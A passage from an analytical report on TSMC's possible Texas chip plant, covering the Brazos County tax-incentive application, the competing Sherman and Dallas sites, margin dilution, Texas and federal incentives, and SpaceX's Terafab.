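TSMC learned in Arizona how expensive it is to start without local suppliers and trained workers. In early 2025 Wei said that getting permits there took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and that TSMC had found it cheaper to ship sulphuric acid across the Pacific and truck it to Phoenix than to buy it in the United States. Arizona has since gained suppliers and trained workers. TSMC would have to rebuild part of that network in Texas, although Samsung and Texas Instruments have long made chips in the state and some suppliers are already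 there.

A second site also conflicts with TSMC's plan for controlling its American costs. On the October call, finance chief Wendell Huang said the company would use the growing scale of its Arizona operation to improve its cost structure, according to 张. Every fab built in Texas instead of Phoenix reduces that benefit. This is a strong argument for keeping a single fab in Phoenix, but it weakens as the Texas project grows, because a campus of several fabs could eventually support its own suppliers. That may be one reason the first press reports described a hub rather than a single plant.

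### What overseas fabs cost TSMC

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. Overseas fabs cost more to run than those in Taiwan, so they lower the company's overall margin. TSMC calls this effect dilution. EconoTimes reports that overseas production could reduce gross margin "by 3% to 4%" in the next few years, meaning percentage points. In the October transcript, Huang forecast dilution of nearly two percentage points for 2026, widening to three or four over the next few years as more American fabs start production.

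The near-term forecast has improved slightly since July, when TSMC still expected dilution of two to three points in the early stages. On the same call, Huang forecast that the start of 2-nanometre production would dilute margins by three to four points in the second half of 2026. The two effects are easy to confuse because the numbers match, but the 2-nanometre dilution has a different cause and should fade as the process matures.

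Applied to the third quarter's revenue of $46.7 billion, the overseas dilution comes to:

| Dilution from overseas fabs | Gross profit lost in one quarter |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $0.93 billion |
| 3 percentage points | $1.40 billion |
| 4 percentage points | $1.87 billion |

TSMC's gross profit for the quarter was about $31 billion, which already reflects some dilution, so subtracting all of these losses would count some of them twice. If the quarter included about two percentage points of dilution and the dilution grew to four, gross margin would fall from 66.4% to 64.4%, and gross profit would drop by $0.93 billion to about $30.1 billion. The 4% is a share of revenue, and applying it to gross profit instead would put the full effect at only $1.24 billion, about a third too low.

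The dilution depends on how much revenue comes from overseas fabs and how far their margin is below the margin at home. As a hypothetical example, if overseas fabs brought in 10% of revenue at a margin 35 points lower, they would reduce the company's average margin by 3.5 points. A small share of production can therefore have a noticeable effect, and a large Texas campus could add to it. Huang's forecast covers the next few years, so it probably leaves out a Texas plant that would open in 2031.

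TSMC can afford the dilution. Even after losing four percentage points of margin, it would still have one of the highest margins in manufacturing, and it recovers part of the cost by charging more for American-made chips. The dilution is a much stronger reason to build slowly and bargain for subsidies than to not build at all.

### Taiwan's objections

Many people in Taiwan see TSMC as part of the island's defence. They argue that other countries have a strong interest in protecting Taiwan as long as they depend on its chips, an idea known as the silicon shield. If the United States can make those chips at home, it may have less reason to help. Critics also fear that suppliers, engineers and well-paid jobs will follow the fabs abroad.

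These objections predate the Texas plan. When TSMC raised its Arizona investment to $165 billion in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of giving up the company in return for American protection. At a press conference with President Lai Ching-te a few days later, Wei said that customer demand drove the decision and that TSMC would continue to expand in Taiwan.

The argument resumed with the trade agreement. Lutnick said the United States aimed to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Vice-premier Cheng Li-chiun, who had led Taiwan's negotiators, replied in February 2026 that this was impossible, because Taiwan had built its network of chip companies over decades and could not simply relocate it. Taiwan's economy ministry had estimated a much smaller shift in January, with the United States having about 15% of the two countries' combined capacity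 for advanced chips in 2030 and 20% in 2036.

TSMC's own figure for its newest technology is higher. Under the earlier $165 billion plan, it expected about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and later chips to be in Arizona. The July expansion and any fabs in Texas could raise that share, unless TSMC builds equally fast in Taiwan. For now it is building faster there, with 13 plants under construction that make up about 70% of the total Wei gave in October. He also announced another N3 fab in the southern city of Tainan that month. In January, management described Taiwan as TSMC's main production base, according to StatementDog.

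Taiwan's government also limits which technology chipmakers may use abroad. Officials described the rule in late 2025 as "N-2", meaning that any process used abroad must be at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. The previous standard required a gap of one generation.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began volume production of N2 in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to do the same with A14 in 2028. If A16, which comes between them, counts as a separate generation, N2 will be two generations behind in 2028 and TSMC could then make it in the United States. If A16 is only a version of N2, TSMC would have to wait for A14's successor. That stricter count would be hard to reconcile with TSMC's plans for 2-nanometre production in Arizona, so the government probably uses a looser one.

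On either count, an American fab could not be the first to make A14 chips, as Trump said the fifth Phoenix fab would be. The rule would be less of an obstacle to the Brazos County plant. By 2031, N2 will have been in production in Taiwan for more than five years, and A14 for about three. So the plant could very probably use N2, but permission to use A14 would depend on how quickly TSMC introduces A14's successors in Taiwan.

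## Which Texas sites have been named, and what do the filings describe?

By early December 2026, TSMC had been linked to three Texas locations besides the Terafab site. TSMC itself has submitted documents for only one of them, Brazos County.

| Place | Proposed project | Link to TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Up to six fabs | Weak: unnamed sources in one newspaper |
| Sherman | Two fabs for $45 billion | Inferred: the documents do not name the manufacturer |
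| Brazos County | One or more fabs for $22.6 billion | Direct: a TSMC subsidiary applied for a tax reduction |

### Dallas and Sherman

The Dallas report dates from September, when Economic Daily News wrote about a second American hub. A more specific candidate, Sherman, appeared on 3 November in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) reported that Texas development documents described a $45 billion investment in two fabs by an unidentified manufacturer. Sherman is about 65 miles north of Dallas, close enough that the September sources could have had it in mind.

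That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the press reported TSMC's interest in the Dallas area, people were likely to assume that any large, unnamed chip project nearby was TSMC's. The missing name isn't evidence for or against TSMC's involvement, since development agencies routinely keep companies anonymous during negotiations.

The price suggests that the unnamed manufacturer is probably not Texas Instruments extending its existing site in Sherman. The two fabs would cost $45 billion, or $22.5 billion each, which suggests advanced processors or memory. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Semiconductor Snapshot* puts the potential cost of the Sherman site at $40 billion for up to four fabs, or $10 billion each. Texas Instruments mostly makes analogue chips, which handle things like power and sensor signals, on older and cheaper processes.

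Other companies also build fabs of that kind. Samsung and Intel make advanced processors in the United States, and the memory maker Micron has announced up to $100 billion for four fabs in New York State, or $25 billion each. Micron's cost per fab fits the Sherman figure about as well as TSMC's does.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2023) records a $1 billion factory in Sherman for GlobalWafers, which makes the blank 300-millimetre silicon wafers that advanced fabs use. The factory could attract any of these companies to Sherman, so it doesn't help identify the chipmaker. Wafers are also easy to transport, so the factory could supply a fab elsewhere in Texas.

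### The applicant and the land in Brazos County

Brazos County officials confirmed on Monday, 23 November, that TSMC was considering the county. The same day, the local television station KXXV put the project at $22.6 billion (*TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility*, 2026). The county is about three hours' drive south of Dallas, so it can't be the site the September sources meant.

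The details come from an application to the Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation programme (JETI), which lowers school property taxes for large new projects. The state comptroller, who oversees the programme, published the application as number J0055 under the name TSMC Arizona, the subsidiary that runs the Phoenix fabs. TSMC may have applied through that subsidiary because it was already its American manufacturing company, so the name doesn't mean that the Texas project is part of the Arizona pledge.

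TSMC probably submitted the application before 23 November, the submission date that Taiwan's public broadcaster reported (謝 (2026), in *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*). That was more likely the day the application became public. The comptroller had already recommended it by 26 November, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026), and three days would be very little time to review a $22.6 billion project.

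The site is south of College Station, the home of Texas A&M University. Cedar News' *TSMC’s plant could reshape Brazos County’s economy and utilities* (2026) places it in Brazos County's Precinct 1, north of Koppe Bridge Road and west of I&GN Road. KXXV's *TSMC seeks school tax break for proposed College Station semiconductor campus* (2026) reports that it is in College Station's extraterritorial jurisdiction, a belt of land outside the city limits where the city has some planning powers. The site is also in the College Station school district, so the district has a say in the tax reduction.

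GeekRadar gives the area as about 3,232 acres, or about five square miles. *22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban* (2026), from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz, gives about 1,300 hectares, which matches because 3,232 acres is 1,308 hectares. The figure describes the proposed reinvestment zone, the area in which the tax agreement could apply. TSMC would not need to build on all of it.

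### What the plant would make

The application covers "front-end" manufacturing of logic chips, the stage that forms the circuits on the wafer. Logic chips process data rather than store it. The description does not include packaging, which comes later, so TSMC would probably send finished wafers from Brazos County to a packaging plant in Arizona or Asia.

The plant would use a 2-nanometre "or more advanced" process, which in TSMC's terms means N2, A16, A14 or a later node. N2 is therefore the oldest process it would run. *TSMC-Planungen* (Kahle, 2026), an article for the German site WinFuture, reverses this by describing processes down to 2 nanometres, which would make N2 the most advanced. TSMC could still choose a newer process than N2 before production starts in 2031, within whatever limits Taiwan's government sets.

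TSMC intends the chips for AI, high-performance computing and mobile devices. These categories are too broad to identify a customer. Together they account for most of TSMC's revenue, so nearly all of its large customers could use such a plant.

Downing reports that the filing also lists an in-fab mask shop. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A lithography machine prints that pattern on the wafer by shining light through the mask or, in the most advanced machines, reflecting light off it. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and even a small defect in one can spoil every die it prints. The mask shop draws the patterns with electron beams, then inspects and repairs the masks. With a shop on site, TSMC could replace a damaged mask or introduce a design change without waiting for a delivery from Taiwan.

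One mask shop can serve several fabs, so it is slightly more than a site with a single fab would need. It might also supply Phoenix. But the mask shop is only weak evidence of a larger plan, because an applicant has every reason to list all the equipment it might want the tax agreement to cover.

According to 謝, TSMC expects more than 9,800 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones, with average pay of about $133,000 a year. Permanent staff would therefore earn at least $266 million a year. The investment comes to about $11 million per permanent job because fabs are highly automated.

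### One fab or several

The phrase "one or more" leaves the number of fabs open, but the job figures suggest one. In Arizona, TSMC expects to employ 18,000 people itself at 12 plants and a research centre, or about 1,500 per plant. At that rate, 2,000 jobs would be plenty for one large fab but few for two.

The cost suggests the same, since two fabs for $22.6 billion would cost $11.3 billion each, roughly half of what TSMC's other American plans imply. In 2023 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a 2-nanometre fab making about 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion. At that rate, $22.6 billion would buy capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month. The actual capacity could well be lower, because construction costs more in the United States than in Taiwan and the mask shop would take part of the money.

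The zone in Brazos County, however, is far larger than one fab needs. TSMC's second plot in Phoenix, about 900 acres, has room for at least five fabs, and at one fab per 180 acres the Brazos County zone could hold about 18. Six fabs of the kind Economic Daily News described would take up about a third of the zone, leaving space for roads, power equipment and water treatment even if some of the land is unsuitable for building.

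TSMC therefore seems to have chosen a site for several fabs, but the filing includes a budget for only the first. The others are optional, and TSMC could leave the rest of the land empty for years if demand is weaker than expected.

### Where the $22.6 billion would go

Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the budget, according to Downing. They include the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect wafers, some of which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Subtracting them from the total leaves about $8.6 billion for everything else:

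$$22.6 - 14.0 = 8.6$$

Most of this remainder would presumably go on the building and its clean rooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and on power, water and gas systems. Some would go on preparing the site.

Equipment makes up about 62% of the cost, compared with 70 to 80% in a typical advanced fab. High American construction costs or the expense of preparing a site with no existing plant could explain the difference. TSMC might also put up a larger building than it means to fill at first. Chipmakers often do this because adding machines to a finished clean room is much quicker than building another one.

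Kahle reports two totals from the application, about $21.7 billion for a construction period from 2027 to 2031 and about $22.6 billion for the whole investment. The $0.9 billion difference may be spending outside those years or on items the first total excludes, such as land. Land alone is unlikely to account for it. TSMC paid $197 million for its second plot in Phoenix, or about $219,000 an acre. At that price, the whole Brazos County zone would cost about $0.7 billion, and rural land outside College Station should cost much less.

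TSMC has budgeted most of the equipment for 2030, so that year would take more than $7 billion of the $21.7 billion total, and the other four years would average less than $3.7 billion. TSMC can afford even the peak year, since it plans to spend $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026.

The order of spending also reduces TSMC's early risk. Under this budget, the company would end 2029 with a building on the site and more than half of the equipment money unspent. It could then postpone the machines if demand had weakened, or install them in Phoenix instead. An unfinished fab would still be expensive to own, but TSMC would not have committed the full $22.6 billion at the groundbreaking.

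A project that starts construction in 2027 would miss the December 2026 deadline for the federal tax credit unless Congress extends the deadline or TSMC begins some qualifying work early.

### Comparing Brazos County with the Arizona average

The Brazos County project's cost looks similar to the average for a facility in the Arizona plan. Dividing the $265 billion pledge by 12 facilities gives about $22.1 billion each, $0.5 billion less than the Brazos County project.

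The close match is partly luck. The pledge also covers a research centre, the first Phoenix fab with its older N4 process, and two packaging plants, which usually cost less than fabs. Compared with the upper limit of $26.5 billion for each of the ten fabs, the Brazos County figure would look slightly low. However, the Texas figure includes a mask shop and the cost of starting on empty land. The two programmes also run over different years, so inflation affects them differently.

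The comparison shows that TSMC has not filed an obviously inflated or token figure for Texas, but it can't show which state would be cheaper. To find that out, TSMC would have to price the same fab in both states, which it has probably done.

### Arizona as the alternative

In the application, TSMC also considers buying and developing a new parcel of land in Arizona. Kahle says the company would benefit there from nearby fabs, established suppliers and existing training programmes. Local officials say Brazos County offers engineers and technicians around Texas A&M, good transport links and an international airport in the region.

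The application's alternative to Texas is a new parcel in Arizona, even though TSMC already has nearly 2,000 acres in Phoenix. TSMC would have little reason to buy more land if it could fit this project there without giving up a planned fab. The application therefore suggests that TSMC regards its Phoenix land as largely taken by the 12 facilities it has announced. It also strengthens the case that a Texas plant would be additional to the $265 billion pledge, since the project would need land outside the present campus even if it were built in Arizona.

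TSMC presents the tax reduction as essential to bringing the investment to Texas, and a credible rival site supports that argument. So the company has an incentive to make Arizona look attractive and the choice of Texas look undecided. It may prefer Texas more strongly than the application suggests.

TSMC has said publicly that it has not made a final investment decision. According to 謝, it told an American business newspaper that it had submitted the documents to keep communication with the local community transparent during the evaluation. That explanation plays down the fact that the documents are an application for a tax reduction, but it fits Wei's statement in October that the company was still deliberating.

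### Are Sherman and Brazos County rivals?

The two sites can be competing for TSMC's fab only if TSMC is the unnamed manufacturer in Sherman. If another company is behind the Sherman project, both projects could go ahead, and they would compete mainly for construction crews and equipment installers.

The cost per fab is almost identical, at $22.5 billion in Sherman and $22.6 billion for a single fab in Brazos County. This may just be what an advanced American fab costs, since the Arizona average and Micron's plan are also in the low to mid-$20 billion range. The similarity therefore may not mean that both estimates came from the same company.

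None of the accounts of the Brazos County application mentions Sherman. That is weaker evidence than it would normally be that the two sites are not competing, because TSMC had a reason to leave out a second Texas site. The comptroller has to find that the company would not invest in Texas without the tax agreement, so naming Sherman as a fallback would undermine the application.

TSMC seems unlikely to want both sites, which would total $67.6 billion and at least three fabs. They are about 240 miles apart by road, and the company would have to find suppliers and train staff in two new places while it was still building in Phoenix. More probably, the Sherman site belongs to another manufacturer or was one of several that TSMC's teams looked at. The Brazos County application makes both explanations more plausible than they were on 3 November, when Sherman was the only specific site in the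 news. As of early December, no public document had settled the question.

### Reactions in Arizona and Texas

Some Arizona coverage treated the application as a setback. Mencinger's *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, published on 28 November, described the state as "on the back burner" for further expansion. The phrase refers only to growth beyond the existing plan, and it overstates TSMC's position, since the company still lists Arizona as an option for that growth. Six days after the article, TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab and opened the South Campus. Arizona has little to lose from a Texas plant in the short run, but it could lose the expansion that would have followed the twelfth facility.

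Brazos County officials welcomed the project and said the county would consider its own tax reductions, hoping to gain jobs, new businesses and better infrastructure. They also promised a public meeting, which the county scheduled within two days, according to KXXV's *Town hall set as Brazos County considers potential TSMC chip facility* (2026).

Water was an early concern. In early December, *TSMC eyes Brazos Valley for new chip factory* (Darko, 2026) discussed how the plant would affect the region's groundwater. College Station depends on wells, and a fab would be a very large new customer. The city and Texas A&M had already opposed a private company's plans to pump groundwater in the district and sell it elsewhere.

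Darko (2026) reports in *Brazos County holds town hall on proposed $22.9B TSMC chip plant*, published on 8 December, that residents left the meeting with unanswered questions about the plant's location and what officials had negotiated in private. The figure in the headline is $0.3 billion higher than the one in the application, which is too small a difference to change the comparison with Arizona.

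The complaint about secrecy is understandable, because TSMC's teams had been in Texas since at least mid-October, but the public learned of the Brazos County site only on 23 November, when the application was ready for the state's review. The comptroller recommended the application days later. Residents' next chance to comment was the school district's hearing, scheduled for 10 December at 5 p.m. (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*, 2026).

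## What do Texas tax incentives offer, and how far does an application commit the company?

TSMC has asked Texas for lower school taxes on a plant it has not promised to build. State rules let a company apply at low cost and withdraw later.

### How JETI works

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 5* set JETI's rules in 2023 and replaced an older school-tax programme, Chapter 313. Factories, high-tech research sites, natural-resource projects, critical infrastructure and power plants that can run on demand can qualify, but wind farms, solar farms and battery storage cannot. TSMC's fab, the subject of application J0055, falls under the act as a manufacturing facility.

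Texas school districts levy one property tax for operations and another for repaying debt. JETI lowers only the operations tax. For ten years, the district taxes the new buildings and equipment at 50% of their market value, or 25% in a federally designated "opportunity zone". The company also pays no operations tax on them from the year after it signs the agreement through the year it finishes construction. These reductions don't apply to land or inventory. GeekRadar reports that TSMC's 50% reduction would run from 2032 to 2041.

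In return, the company has to create a minimum number of jobs and invest a minimum amount. The thresholds rise with the county's population, from 10 jobs and $20 million to 75 jobs and $200 million. Brazos County had about 234,000 residents at the 2020 census, which puts its minimum at 35 jobs and $50 million. TSMC's forecast of more than 2,000 permanent jobs is nearly 60 times the required number, but a forecast in an application is not binding. The Texas Governor's Office's *JETI Public Listing* (2026) includes a $1.2 billion paper mill in Orange, Texas, where the company expects to create 189 jobs but would be required to create only 10.

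An application passes through four steps:

| Step | Time allowed | TSMC's application |
|---|---|---|
| The comptroller reviews it | 60 days once it is complete | Recommended by 26 November |
| The governor decides | 30 days after receiving it | Due by about 26 December |
| The school district holds a hearing and decides | 30 days after receiving it | Hearing scheduled for 10 December, decision due by about 26 December |
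| The governor, district and company negotiate and sign an agreement | Up to a year | Possible only if the governor and district both agree |

The Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on Selected Major Agreements* (2025) found that the comptroller had recommended 12 applications between January 2024 and July 2025, but only two had led to signed agreements by the end of that period. The other ten were still under consideration or negotiation. A recommendation is therefore little help in predicting when a company will sign, and even less in predicting when it will build.

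### What happens if a company breaks its promises

Companies report on their jobs and wages every two years. If a company falls short of the required number of jobs in two consecutive reports, it owes the state twice the average annual wage for each missing job. At the average pay of $133,000 in TSMC's application, missing all 35 jobs would cost the company about $9.3 million. A separate penalty applies if average pay does not exceed 110% of the industry average. Neither penalty can exceed the tax the company has saved.

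The governor or the school district can also end the agreement if the company falls short on required jobs or wages, after giving it 180 days to fix the problem or dispute it. The state then recovers all the lost tax, with interest. That is a serious threat for a working fab, but TSMC could meet the jobs requirement with a small fraction of the staff it forecasts.

A company that never builds has no tax savings to repay. Before signing an agreement, it risks little more than the $30,000 application fee and the cost of preparing the documents. When it signs, it must provide a performance bond, a financial guarantee that it will keep to the terms, so walking away after that could cost more, depending on the size of the bond. The auditors found that the governor's office needed better checks on whether these bonds were valid.

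If TSMC signed an agreement in 2027, it could also ask to postpone the ten-year tax reduction until as late as January 2038. The comptroller would have to confirm that the project would still generate enough tax revenue, and the governor or the district could object.

### Why applicants name another state

Before recommending an application, the comptroller must find that the agreement is "a compelling factor in a competitive site selection determination" and that the company would not invest in Texas without it. The comptroller must also expect the project to generate enough state and local tax revenue within 20 years to offset the operating tax lost under the agreement.

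Applicants must provide proof of the alternative sites they are considering, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI)*. Community Impact's *Aviation semiconductor manufacturers apply for Texas property tax breaks* (2024) reports that one application failed because it had no competing site outside Texas. An applicant therefore has to name a competing site even if it has nearly made its choice.

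The evidence that a company has alternatives to Texas can be fairly thin. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, applied in 2024 to build a chip plant in Bryan, also in Brazos County, and named Oregon and New York as its other finalists. In the application, published by the Texas Comptroller, the company said confidentiality agreements prevented it from describing its talks with other states, so it compared their publicly advertised incentives. That shows Substrate had possible alternatives, but not that any state had made it an offer.

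TSMC's alternative of building in Arizona is easier to believe because the company already runs a fab there. But TSMC says it might build there partly because the application form requires such a statement. The comptroller's recommendation adds some outside scrutiny, though officials rely heavily on what an applicant tells them. In the recommendation for Terafab, for example, the Texas Comptroller said the examination was based on information from the application.

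### What the reduction would be worth to TSMC

In a simple calculation, the yearly saving is the value of the property, multiplied by the share exempted and the school operating tax rate. The state's estimate for TSMC uses the standard 50% reduction. At an illustrative rate of $0.67 per $100 of taxable value, which is not College Station's official rate, a $22.6 billion plant would save:

$$\$22.6\text{ billion} \times 0.50 \times 0.0067 \approx \$76\text{ million a year}$$

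Each cent added to the rate would raise the saving by about $1.1 million. A saving of $76 million a year would total more than $750 million over ten years.

The comptroller's estimate is less than half of that. According to GeekRadar, TSMC would owe $759.3 million in school operating tax over 20 years without the agreement and $405.2 million with it, a saving of $354.1 million. The saving averages $23.6 million a year over the 15 years of construction and reduced taxes.

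Depreciation explains most of the difference, because most of the budget is for chipmaking machines, which lose value quickly. The state expects TSMC to pay about $35 million a year in operating tax by 2042, after the reduction ends. At the illustrative rate, that implies property worth $5.2 billion, less than a quarter of the original investment. The simple calculation therefore gives a reasonable figure for a new plant but one that is far too high for an old plant.

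The saving equals about 1.6% of the plant's cost and is less than TSMC's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $508 million. A saving this size could make the difference between two otherwise almost equal sites, but it could not make up for a serious shortage of water, power or workers.

### Other support from Texas

According to *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing* (Cobler, 2026), the legislature has put more than $1.5 billion into chip incentives since 2023. Some of that money goes through the Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund, which makes grants to chip companies and universities. In September 2025 the state announced a $250 million grant from the fund for Samsung's plant in Taylor. The fund has also supported SpaceX. A grant of similar size to TSMC would equal about 70% of the company's estimated JETI saving and would arrive much sooner. Neither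 TSMC nor the state had announced one by early December.

Counties and cities can reduce their own property taxes under a separate law, Chapter 312. TSMC's site lies outside College Station's city limits, so the county's tax matters more than the city's. WTAW's *Brazos County Economic Development Agreement Update Includes Three Technology Projects* (2025) describes what the county has offered before:

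- For Substrate, it agreed to cut the operating part of its tax on new real property by 80% for five years and by 50% for another five.
- For a $700 million data and research centre, it agreed to a 50% cut for ten years, worth at most $13 million.
- For an expansion of Honeywell's electronic chemicals plant, it agreed to a 50% cut for five years.

TSMC could reasonably ask for terms at least as good as Substrate's. But those terms cover real property (land and buildings), so if the county used the same wording for TSMC, the $14 billion of equipment would probably get no tax relief.

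### The federal tax credit and its deadline

The federal investment credit is worth far more than anything Texas has offered. In July 2025, Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment for plants that start operating after that year. If the whole Brazos County budget qualified, the credit would be worth $7.9 billion, or about 22 times the JETI saving. The actual credit would be smaller because land and some office space do not qualify, but the credit for equipment alone could be $4.9 billion.

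TSMC's planned start in 2027 would miss the credit's deadline of 31 December 2026 unless Congress extended it. Starting earlier on the site would conflict with JETI, which covers only buildings constructed after the parties sign the agreement. If the governor and the school district used all the time they have, TSMC would have less than a week before the deadline to sign the agreement and start work.

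Under federal rules, a company can also begin construction for tax purposes by paying or incurring at least 5% of a project's cost, provided it then keeps the work moving. That would be about $1.1 billion for the whole Brazos County budget. JETI would still cover machines ordered in December if they reached the site after the agreement was signed. TSMC has the cash, but it would be committing more than a billion dollars to a project it describes as undecided. TSMC seems more likely to wait for Congress, which would fit Bloomberg's report that the Texas campus depended on an extension.

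The deadline may also give Phoenix an advantage. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab there 27 days before the cut-off. If that work qualifies and Congress does nothing, the fifth fab would earn a credit worth billions of dollars and a Texas fab started in 2027 would earn none. But the new Arizona parcel that TSMC named as its alternative to Brazos County would face the same deadline, so the credit doesn't favour either site.

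Direct federal grants are a less likely source of funding. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion in 2024 for its first three Phoenix fabs, but the government has since committed most of the original grant budget to other projects.

### What became of Samsung's applications

Samsung's search for a site in 2021 is the closest precedent for TSMC's. Samsung sought incentives from several Texas authorities at once for a $17 billion fab. Community Impact's *Travis County begins incentives negotiations with Samsung* (2021) reports that the company had already rejected almost $650 million over five years from the city of Austin and asked for a full 25-year tax exemption. Samsung was also applying to the school district in Taylor, a small city north-east of Austin, and told the state that it was considering Arizona, New York and South Korea.

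The Taylor school board approved the application on 30 June under the code name "Project Colin". The public learned that the applicant was Samsung about two weeks later, from state records described in Community Impact's *Texas comptroller records show Taylor ISD Chapter 313 agreement* (2021). Samsung chose Taylor in November and started construction the following year. It planned to begin production in 2024, then moved the date to 2026.

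Samsung's Taylor application led to a fab, but its talks with Austin and Travis County over the same project did not. Someone counting applications and negotiations in 2021 could have expected two plants when Samsung intended only one. This is a good reason not to add the Sherman and Brazos County projects together.

In 2022 Samsung followed with much larger applications, seeking tax reductions on 11 more plants in Taylor and Austin that would cost more than $190 billion in total. Community Impact's *Samsung proposal for expansions in Taylor* (2022) puts the Taylor share at $167.6 billion and about 8,200 jobs. Chapter 313 was due to expire at the end of that year, so Samsung had a strong reason to apply for every plant it might want. It said at the time that it had no specific plans to build the 11 plants.

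Two years later, Samsung agreed to a federal grant tied to about $37 billion of investment in Texas. That investment covered two advanced fabs and a research fab in Taylor, including the fab from the 2021 application, and an expansion in Austin. It was less than a fifth of the roughly $210 billion in the combined 2021 and 2022 applications. The two totals are not fully comparable, because even the earliest of the 11 plants was not due to open until about 2034. But the gap shows that a chipmaker may apply for tax relief on plants it has not decided to build.

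TSMC's application looks more like Samsung's from 2021. It describes one project with a yearly budget and a production date. TSMC was also not rushing to apply before the programme expired, since JETI runs until the end of 2033.

### Substrate's plant in Bryan

Substrate proposed a $10 billion plant with 2,000 employees at RELLIS, a Texas A&M research campus. Its long-term projection was $108 billion by 2064, according to CoStar's *California firm seeks tax breaks to build semiconductor plant in Texas*. The company had not applied for any permits because it had not settled on a final site.

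Brazos County signed a tax agreement with Substrate in 2024, but construction had not started by late October 2025, WTAW reported. Substrate also had no signed JETI agreement as of July 2025, when the state's only two were with a jet fuel producer and an aircraft manufacturer. The county agreement runs from 2026 to 2035 and offers the largest reduction in the first five years, so Substrate loses some of the benefit each year it goes without a building.

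The county has therefore already approved tax relief for one huge chip plant, Substrate's, that was still unbuilt a year later. That is weak evidence that TSMC would also fail to build, because Substrate had never run a commercial fab and would have needed to raise most of the money. Lack of money is a common reason for announced factories to fail, but TSMC could pay for its plant from its own cash. The company could still decide that Phoenix was better or that it didn't need the capacity.

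### Would the plants come anyway?

Critics argue that programmes like JETI mostly reward companies for decisions they have already made. Nathan Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied Chapter 313 and estimated in 2018 that no more than 15% of the companies would have invested in another state without it. The same year, the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on US incentives and concluded that they changed between 2% and 25% of companies' decisions.

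If TSMC would come only because of the agreement, the $354.1 million tax saving would cost the public about $177,000 for each of 2,000 permanent jobs. If the agreement had a 15% chance of changing TSMC's decision, the expected cost per job gained would be about $1.2 million. Taxpayers across Texas would bear most of this cost, because state school funding largely replaces operating tax that a district doesn't collect. The College Station board therefore has less reason to refuse the agreement than the size of the tax cut suggests.

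The state replies that companies compare total costs, and that Texas's high property taxes put it at a disadvantage for projects with expensive equipment. Substrate, for example, noted in its application that Texas taxes business equipment and New York does not. *Understanding Chapter 313* (2021), from TTARA, a business-backed taxpayers' association, made the state's argument for the old programme. Austin Business Journal's *Texas' new incentives tool is ready* (2024) credits Chapter 313 with helping to secure Samsung's plants and Tesla's factory near Austin.

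JETI also addresses some of the complaints about Chapter 313. The old programme could cap a plant's taxable value at $100 million or less, however much the plant cost, while JETI normally leaves half the value taxable once the plant is finished. The new law bans companies from paying school districts in connection with an agreement, because such payments had given districts a reason to approve almost any application. It also excludes wind and solar projects, which have to go where the wind, sun and power lines are. A chip fab can go to many more places, so Jensen's estimate for the old programme may be too low for TSMC.

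The comptroller's figures allow a rough test of the two positions. Texas would collect $759.3 million in school operating tax if TSMC built without an agreement and $405.2 million if it built with one. Assuming an agreement made the plant certain, Texas could expect to collect more of this tax by signing one only if the chance of TSMC building without it were below about 53%. Counting the school debt tax, county tax and the plant's effect on the local economy would raise that threshold, while counting the cost of new roads, water supply and public services would lower it.

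## What is Terafab, and what part might TSMC play in it?

Terafab is a chip complex that SpaceX plans to build with Tesla in Grimes County, next to the county where TSMC has applied for a tax reduction. Elon Musk, who runs both SpaceX and Tesla, said on 7 October 2026 that the two companies would operate the complex themselves. Eight days later, C.C. Wei said TSMC had to run any fab it took part in. The two sides had not announced a deal by early December.

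### What Musk plans to build

Musk launched Terafab in March 2026 and at first planned to build it in Austin, with Tesla and SpaceX running it together (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). SpaceX says it aims to produce "one terawatt of compute hardware each year", meaning chips that would together draw a terawatt when running. That is roughly twice the average output of all American power stations. Electrek (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock market prospectus describes two kinds of chip, one for Tesla's robots and cars and one for the data centres SpaceX wants to put in orbit.

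The Grimes County complex would fall far short of that aim. Bernstein analysts estimated that a terawatt a year would take $5 trillion and up to 358 fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*. The full Grimes County plan would cost $119 billion, about 2.4% of that sum.

Chipmakers usually make processors, make memory and package chips in separate plants, often in different countries. Musk wants Terafab to do all three in one building, so that engineers can make a chip, test it and revise the design without shipping anything. The building would have 100 million square feet of space, or about 2,300 acres. That is more than the land area of TSMC's whole Phoenix site, though the building could have several floors.

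All of Terafab's chips would go to Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). As planned, Terafab is therefore not a foundry and would not give Apple or Nvidia any new American capacity. SpaceX also does not expect it to replace TSMC and other suppliers. Tom's Hardware quotes the company telling investors that it would keep buying a significant share of its computing hardware from outside suppliers.

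### The partners and what binds them

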